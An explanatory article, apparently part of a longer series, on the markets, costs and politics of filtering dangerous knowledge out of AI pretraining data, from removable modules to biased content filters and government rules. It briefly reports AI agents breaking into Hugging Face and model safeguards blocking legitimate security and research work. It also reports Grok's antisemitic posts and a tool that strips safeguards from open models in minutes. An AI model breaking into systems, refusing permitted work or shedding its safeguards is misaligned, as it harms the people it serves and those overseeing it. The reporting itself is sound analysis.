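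Closed models lose their lead quickly too. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at 58.2 percent and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Open models have historically taken six to twelve months to narrow the gap with leading closed ones, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation republished by The Irish Times. For a product that competes on general ability, a useful life of a year or less is therefore a safer assumption than several years.

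General models also improve in specialist fields. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Metro Libre reports that K3.1 Pro makes 65 percent fewer false statements than before, which helps with financial work. A company selling a specialist finance model would have to stay ahead of such improvements.

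A specialist can keep up more cheaply by taking the newest open model and training it on its own data. This works for adding knowledge but not for removing it, because the open model has already learned the unwanted material in pretraining. A company that promises customers a model without certain knowledge has to pretrain a new one or find a base model whose training data someone else has filtered. Such products therefore have the highest fixed costs and are the least likely to benefit from other companies' progress.

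### Selling different levels of knowledge

Most customers have no use for a model that knows advanced virology, but a vaccine laboratory might pay well for one. Companies currently serve both mainly by selling one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This requires no extra pretraining, and the company can change a safeguard without altering the weights. But the knowledge stays in both versions, and Roland and colleagues point out that refusals and classifiers need adjusting for every release.

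Safeguards can also turn away legitimate customers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial model. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that the model's safeguards blocked the work, and suggests the model was probably Claude Fable 5. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI has had a milder problem. He researches AI safety, but writes that Fable's safeguards have begun to flag some of his work on making training runs more efficient (O'Brien, 2026).

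A company could instead train a separate model for each level of knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the cost as prohibitive for frontier models. O'Brien has proposed a cheaper arrangement, in which the company would pretrain one model on filtered text and then make two products from it. More than 99 percent of users would get a general version, which might have the biology knowledge of a first-year doctoral student. For the second version, the company would continue pretraining on the text it had filtered out, along with other sensitive material, and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. The proposal assumes that few people need the dangerous knowledge for good purposes and that the risk of misuse comes mostly from the general public.

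Removable modules, the approach Roland and colleagues call GRAM, would let the company keep a single model and switch subjects on or off for each customer. The table compares the options for a company that wants five versions, a general one and four that each add a subject.

| Method | Pretraining compute | Models to run | Restricted knowledge in the general version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered runs | Five runs | Five | Absent |
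| One filtered base, trained further for each group | About one run | Five | Absent |
| Removable modules | About one run | One, somewhat larger | Switched off or deleted |
| One model with different safeguards | One run | One | Present |

The number of models to run matters because specialist versions have few users. IT之家 reports that the weights of K3.1 Pro are about 5.6 terabytes at full precision. Five complete versions would need 28 terabytes, and the machines reserved for a few hundred virologists might often be idle. In the 800-million-parameter experiment by Roland and colleagues, four modules of about 49 million parameters each made the model only about a quarter larger. Small LoRA add-ons to a filtered base would also avoid the need for complete copies.

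GRAM's saving is fivefold only when its single training run is compared with five separate ones, which Anthropic already considers too expensive. O'Brien's arrangement would save nearly as much pretraining compute. Compared with the current practice of putting different safeguards on one model, GRAM saves nothing and requires new engineering work, so a company's reason for adopting it would have to be better protection.

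A specially trained model might also bring in more revenue. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the company that led the research, quotes a suggestion in Fortune that AI laboratories could sell one model with different capabilities unlocked for different customers. A company could charge more for virology, for example, than for general use. The number of subjects could also grow. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of modules from 4 to 20 in an experiment on children's stories, the model still did well on topics that were switched on, though removal became slightly less effective.

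However, charging for dangerous knowledge would give the company a financial reason to approve more customers. If each approval brings in $40,000 a year, a sales team will want customers approved faster than a safety team would like. This problem exists with vetted access to any model. It would probably help if the people who decide who qualifies didn't earn money on the sale.

### Who would pay, and for what?

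**Regulated professions.** Doctors, lawyers and accountants mainly need accurate answers, and deleting false text is only one way to improve accuracy. They may also need proof that someone has checked the system. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), Andrew Nathaniel Forde of the consultancy KPMG Canada argues that trust in AI is falling behind its use. He compares AI with a bridge, which people cross because engineers, inspectors and a professional body vouch for it. A documented training corpus could be useful evidence in a similar inspection of an AI system, but the customer would be paying for the inspection as much as for the corpus.

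**Schools and parents.** A school wants a tutor that suits children and stays on the subject. An ordinary model with a strict filter on its answers can provide much of this, and the supplier can update the filter when a pupil finds a way around it. A specially trained model may make more sense if it is small. At the prices given earlier, pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model costs roughly $62,500, which a modest number of schools could pay for together. The model would also stay useful for longer because school arithmetic changes little. However, children and teachers may prefer a more capable general assistant.

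**Customers who need clear rights.** A publisher or film studio may worry that a model's training data will expose it to copyright claims. Training only on openly licensed text reduces that risk. But the supplier of a general model could instead offer to pay any legal costs, and many customers might prefer a capable model with that promise. The promise is harder to get for an open-weight model that customers download and run themselves. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* includes a warning that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

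**Governments.** A ministry may want to run a model on its own machines and know what went into it. Some politicians are also asking for narrower systems. At a British parliamentary hearing in October 2026, quoted on O'Brien's discussion page, Sarah Edwards MP questioned why developers need to train models on "everything in the world" if the public sector will use them for specific tasks. Narrow training is not simple, because a model needs a lot of general text to understand requests and write well. But a government could reasonably pay to have a few dangerous subjects removed from an otherwise broad model.

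LawZero's plans show how uncertain this market is. Patriquin reports that the organisation plans to sell products based on Scientist AI but has not decided what they will be. It first aims to build a tool that companies could attach to existing models to limit harmful behaviour, perhaps with the Canadian company Cohere as a partner. It might later build a full alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. Starting with the tool is sensible because it can remain useful when companies replace the underlying model, but selling it would not show whether customers will pay for a whole model trained in this way.

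In the specialist security market, some customers will evidently choose a model because it has the dual-use knowledge that filtering would remove. Microsoft has built a security model called MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, and Hugging Face needed a model that would help it investigate an attack.

### A filtered model on the market

K3.1 Pro is the clearest current example of a widely sold model whose developer advertised removing dual-use data. IT之家 reports that, based on more than 17,500 sessions, it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which evaluates models on real users' tasks. The scores below come from Moonshot's published comparison.

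| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 74.7 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | 20.7 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

The model matches or beats the two closed models at programming but does much worse at hacking. This suggests that a company can remove some hacking data and still sell a model that is competitive at programming. The table does not show how much of the hacking gap came from the filter, because K3.1 Pro might have been weaker at hacking even without it. Moonshot's comparison with its own less restricted version, described earlier, is better evidence of the filter's effect.

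Building on K3 also saved Moonshot the cost of a new pretraining run. Stronger removal would have required filtering the pretraining data too, which would have delayed the product and cost much more.

There is no sign that customers paid extra for the filtering. The price fell, and Moonshot also changed the model's design to make long inputs cheaper to process. Neither the price nor the ranking shows whether buyers saw the missing knowledge as a benefit, tolerated its absence or never noticed.

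### Why the market may supply too little

A model that cannot help someone make a weapon benefits everyone the weapon might have harmed. The company's customers receive only a tiny part of that benefit, and they have to accept a model that knows less. Economists call a benefit to people outside the sale a positive externality, and markets tend to supply too little of a product that has large ones.

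In another invented example, removing virology from the training data makes a model worth $1 a year less to each of two million customers. It also lowers the expected cost of a man-made pandemic by $10 million a year, spread over the whole population. Society gains a net $8 million a year, but each customer sees only a product worth $1 less and may choose an unfiltered competitor at the same price.

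Filtering also protects the public less if competitors don't do it. On Moonshot's internal hacking test, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the filtered K3.1 Pro. An attacker who finds Moonshot's model inadequate can therefore try DeepSeek's, while Moonshot still bears the full commercial cost of filtering.

Customers also can't easily check how well a filter works. A company that removes a few obvious documents can make the same announcement as one that spends months on the problem. O'Brien notes that someone could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", since its reported results look weak to him but the headlines emphasised the reduction. If weak and strong filters get the same publicity, companies have little commercial reason to build a strong one. Independent tests would help. So would publishing the results of a less restricted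 version, as Moonshot did.

### Liability, insurance and procurement

Liability could give a developer a financial reason to care about the public benefit. If it had to pay for harm its model helped cause, removing dangerous knowledge would reduce its expected costs. Liability works less well for the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic, because the damage would exceed what any company could pay and it might be impossible to show which model had helped. A company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it also has less financial reason to prevent an even larger one.

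Insurers could charge less to cover safer models, but they first have to be willing to cover AI. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering AI-related losses, and names false statements, flawed reasoning and blackmail among the concerns. Removing weapons knowledge would do little about any of these. An ordinary business would probably benefit more from curation that reduces false beliefs or improves the model's conduct. Even then, an insurer would need evidence that the trained model causes fewer losses, and a benchmark score is only indirect evidence.

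Market forecasts are a poor guide to demand for specially trained models. Patriquin cites an estimate by Precedence Research that the market for products that manage AI trust, risk and security will grow by nearly 500 percent, to $21 billion a year by 2035, which implies a starting size of about $3.5 billion. But that category is much broader than these models, and a company could spend its whole budget for it on monitoring software.

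Public procurement is more promising because a government represents many of the people who would benefit. It could require filtering in the models it buys, or pay part of the fixed cost and make the result available to others. In the hospital example, if the government contributed $8 million, the company would have $4 million left to recover, which its 200 customers would cover in six months. According to Patriquin, Canada's government has said it intends to collaborate with LawZero.

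### Filtering as a condition for open release

The commercial case is strongest when a company wants to release a model's weights but considers the unfiltered version too dangerous. The alternative to a filtered release is then no release, so even a model with some knowledge missing could add a good deal of value.

Ordinary safeguards are a poor substitute for filtering the training data because they are easy to remove. The Financial Times used a free tool called Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without special hardware. The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. A person close to Meta said the company withholds versions it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds adequate protections. Filtering could be one such protection, though Kawin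 Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warns in the same article that a filtered model may be "naive" and fail to recognise malicious use.

A company can earn money from a model even after giving away its weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, tells Scientific American that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access through its programming interface. Few customers can run K3.1 Pro themselves, because even a compressed copy takes about 1.4 terabytes. Metro Libre reports that a business with yearly revenue above $20 million also needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer the model as a service. Moonshot wants to keep releasing such models, which gives it a reason to filter its training data. The company says it aims not to advance the frontier of hacking ability through open weights, according to The Indian Express.

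Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a related position on 27 July 2026, during a dispute over possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Three days earlier, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had defended open release, and OpenAI and Google signed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

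In his reply, published by Anthropic, Amodei writes that the company has never advocated banning open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposes mandatory pre-release testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks the tests should establish whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions the modular training research by AE Studio and Anthropic as a promising method. He disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, an attacker might use a capable model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

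The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports critics' view that Anthropic disparages open models to protect itself from cheaper competitors. Anthropic does have a financial interest, since it sells access to closed models. But the proposed rule would also apply to its own models, and developers could comply by removing the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic has not yet shown that this is practical for a frontier model, and it is not sure it will ever use GRAM in its own products.

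If mandatory tests blocked the release of models that failed, every developer would have to pay to remove dangerous knowledge before entering the market, and competitors could not gain customers by skipping that step. A developer could also get two products from one training run by keeping the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers and deleting the restricted modules from the copy it gives away.

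The value of such a rule would depend on the test. An easy test might be only a biology exam. A stricter one would also examine the model after fine-tuning and when it is given relevant documents, because filtering alone does not stop either attack. An open release cannot be undone, so a model that barely passes may not be safe enough to release openly.

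## Who decides what counts as harmful or false?

A rule requiring developers to remove dangerous knowledge needs a definition of "dangerous", and so does every filter. Someone has to choose the word list, the labelled examples and the threshold. These choices can cause a filter to delete text that nobody meant to remove, and a developer or government can use the same methods to remove opinions on purpose.

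### What early filters removed by accident

The best-known case is C4, a web corpus that Google built to train its T5 models. Its developers deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad words", mostly sexual ones. This filter ignored context, so it could remove a health leaflet and a pornographic page for the same word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimated that it removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent in white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, many of which were neither sexual nor offensive.

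OpenAI found a similar effect in images. Before training DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, the company filtered out sexual and violent pictures. It reported that this reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent, but of "man" by only 6 percent. When asked for a picture of a chief executive, a model trained on the filtered images produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have contained more sexual images of women than of men, and that the classifier used for filtering may have been biased.

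OpenAI corrected this by reweighting. It trained another classifier to tell filtered data from unfiltered data, and used it to give each remaining image a weight in training:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In a hypothetical example, women appear in 50 percent of the images before filtering and 40 percent afterwards. Giving each remaining image of a woman a weight of 50/40 = 1.25, and each of the others a weight of 50/60 = 0.83, restores the original balance. Reweighting almost eliminated the difference between "woman" and "man" in OpenAI's captions. But it can't bring back content that the filter removed completely. It also returns the model to the proportions of the original data, which may have been biased too.

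### Do newer filters do better?

The problem continued after C4. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods found in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also reduced the representation of groups that face discrimination.

A year later, a larger audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four pretraining filters on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It also ran three guardrails, which are models that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs. The table gives results for the three guardrails and for C4's word list, which came from the image company Shutterstock.

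| Share of sentences flagged | Mentions men | Mentions women | Mentions cisgender people | Mentions transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The percentages are high because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they do not mean that the Shutterstock list would delete three-quarters of all text about transgender people. The gaps alone also do not prove that the filters were wrong, since web text that mentions women may contain more pornography. Another filter, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5 against 5.7 percent) because it lacked the relevant vocabulary. In the most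 extreme result, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3 percent of mentions of Central Americans. The audit analysed any region with at least 50 sentences, so a few repetitive websites could have produced that figure.

Two linguistics students judged whether 500 of the sentences should be kept. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept described two film characters, a young lesbian and an African American drag queen. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures probably overstate the error rate on ordinary text.

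The students' judgements were not neutral either. Their written reasons favoured removing one advertisement for sex work because it treated women as commodities, but keeping a similar one because removing it would make sex workers less visible. The two students gave the same verdict 85 percent of the time, so classifiers trained on each student's labels would have learned slightly different policies.

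The guardrails also reflect their makers' concerns. Among sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, over two-thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts were about intellectual property or privacy, both prominent in Meta's usage policy. For Qwen3Guard, 22.8 percent were about "politically sensitive" topics, a category that was not among the other two guardrails' most common verdicts.

### What governments ask for

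Public authorities have also begun to set rules. They differ in what they want removed and in whether they regulate the training text or only the model's answers.

China's rules are the most specific about training text. A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, sets out basic security requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a developer must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, people must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must pass.

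The document lists 31 risks to check for. Some, such as discrimination and the violation of trade secrets, would be familiar to lawyers at a Western company. Others include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and damaging the country's image. The document also limits excessive caution. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should answer, including questions on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. A model that avoids politics altogether can therefore fail, though the risk list still limits what it may say.

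The United States took a different approach in a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, and sets two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. It does not tell developers which documents to train on. The White House budget office's guidance, issued that December, relies mainly on documentation, such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy, and on a way for users to report biased answers.

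The order itself makes a judgement, because its main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, in which it includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". An agency buying an image generator whose training data had been reweighted, as DALL·E 2's was, would have to decide whether the reweighting had manipulated the representation of women or repaired it.

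The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists filtering and cleaning training data as one possible safety measure. Signing the code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign it must assess four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code does not list opinions to remove, though harmful manipulation is the category closest to a judgment about opinions, since people may disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation.

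| | Who must comply | What the rule covers | Does it require filtering of training text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard | Generative AI services for the public | Illegal content, including political content | Yes, with numerical limits |
| US executive order | Suppliers of language models to federal agencies | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality of answers | No |
| EU code of practice | Developers who sign it | Large-scale risks from the most capable models | No, it is one option |

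The Chinese rule is the easiest of the three to test because it specifies sample sizes and pass marks. It also restricts political opinion more than the other two, so a precise, measurable rule can still be a tool of censorship.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

A company can make these decisions without a government's involvement. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, announced on X that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. He also asked users to reply with "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true, for use in training.

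The plan would have made one model's judgement the standard for the next model's training text. As with textbooks written by models, any mistake or slant in Grok could have spread through the whole corpus.

On 8 July, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Days earlier, according to the Antisemitism Research Center, xAI had released a version meant to be less "politically correct". JTA's *The antisemitic spree by Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) quotes xAI's response that it was "training only truth-seeking" and that X's users helped it find where training could be improved. The company later blamed a change to the bot's instructions, not the underlying model. If that is right, the episode is not evidence about rewriting a corpus, but it does show that a commitment to "truth-seeking" guarantees little when one company defines the term and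 checks its own work.

xAI released Grok 4 the next day. Its announcement credited large-scale reinforcement learning for the model's progress and did not describe a rewritten corpus. The most visible result of Musk's ambition has been Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok that opened in October 2025 and adapted many of its articles from Wikipedia. An encyclopedia is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, and publishing it at least lets readers find the errors.

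### From weapons to viewpoints

The main objection to removing weapons knowledge is that the same tools could remove opinions. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio and a promoter of GRAM, the removable-module method, made this easier to argue in a July 2026 op-ed for *The Wall Street Journal*, *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, republished by Hindustan Times. He wrote that his company had found that, with GRAM, knowledge of bioweapons, offensive cyber and nuclear capabilities, "and even antisemitism", could be routed into compartments and removed.

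This goes beyond the main published experiments. Roland and colleagues did not isolate antisemitism as a subject, and Rosenblatt's article contains no data on it. Even "offensive cyber" is a loose description, since the cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers on operating systems, networks, security and cryptography.

A Plebe's Site, a personal blog, replied by asking who defines a dangerous capability. Its author accepts that weapons are obvious targets but wonders whether hate speech would come next, followed by arguments about the causes of global warming, definitions of "woman" and criticism of the government. Another critic raises a similar worry in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, arguing that the American government could use a pause in releases to make models present its preferred version of the world.

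The blog's objection is technically sound. GRAM needs only labelled examples of a subject, and its training algorithm works the same way whether or not the subject is dangerous. In the experiment on children's stories, the team chose the first topics in alphabetical order.

An opinion is probably harder to remove cleanly than a technical fact. EleutherAI suggested that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in few documents, but antisemitism is neither precise nor rare. Jewish Journal's *The Algorithm Knows* (2026) argues that antisemitism has spread too widely through language for anyone to remove it from a dataset like a defect. A model trained without any text about antisemitism would know little about the Holocaust and might not recognise an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

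A censor may not care how precisely a filter removes information. A developer removing material on pathogen enhancement wants to keep vaccine research and can measure how much the filter damages the model's knowledge of it. But a government that wants a model to know nothing about a protest movement might accept losing everything else written about that period.

Deciding which statements express a harmful opinion is also difficult. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, scored six models on how well they detect and rebut hateful and extremist content. According to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, Claude came first with 80 out of 100 and Grok last with 21. All the models handled traditional antisemitism better than what the ADL calls anti-Zionist tropes. People disagree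 sharply about where criticism of Israel becomes antisemitism, so a developer who used such an index to label training text would be adopting the ADL's view of where that line falls.

### Which safeguards can outsiders check?

One reply to the objection is to filter only narrow topics. Specialists can largely agree on which laboratory steps make a virus more dangerous, but no comparable group can settle what a model should know about immigration. Even a filter with a narrow target can remove unrelated text, though. EleutherAI's filter was aimed only at biological weapons, and it still removed a news report on oil prices. Outsiders can read a developer's stated target and test the finished model on nearby subjects, but they can't confirm that the developer filtered nothing else, because a model may be ignorant of a subject for other reasons.

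A developer or regulator can also publish the criteria. Rosenblatt complains that the United States already runs a licensing system for advanced models "with no statute, published standard or appeal process". Yet he proposes publishing the standard, keeping the exam classified when necessary and letting the exam's creators decide who passes. Keeping exam questions about weapons secret is reasonable because the questions themselves could be hazardous. That reason doesn't apply to a list of political topics, so keeping one secret should count against whoever sets it. Publication is easy to verify, but China's rules are public too, and publishing a bad rule only exposes it to criticism.

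Outside audits can test whether a filter follows its published rule. Stranisci and colleagues audited filters that anyone can download, so they needed no developer's permission. They recommend that developers release word lists with figures on how often the lists flag different groups. A company could publish such figures without revealing the text it removed. The private filters of large companies would need a confidential audit, which companies rarely allow. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* argues that only a fully open training process could prove that nobody had shaped a model's views. Full openness would be the strongest check, but for weapons knowledge it would also expose the documents the filter was meant to withhold.

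Developers can keep text that expresses contested opinions and either label it or, as in contextualization, record who made each claim. Recording who made the claim is safer when people disagree, because someone still has to decide which text to label "extremist" or "false". Outsiders can test part of the result without seeing the corpus by asking the model to explain a disputed view and having people who hold that view judge whether the explanation is fair.
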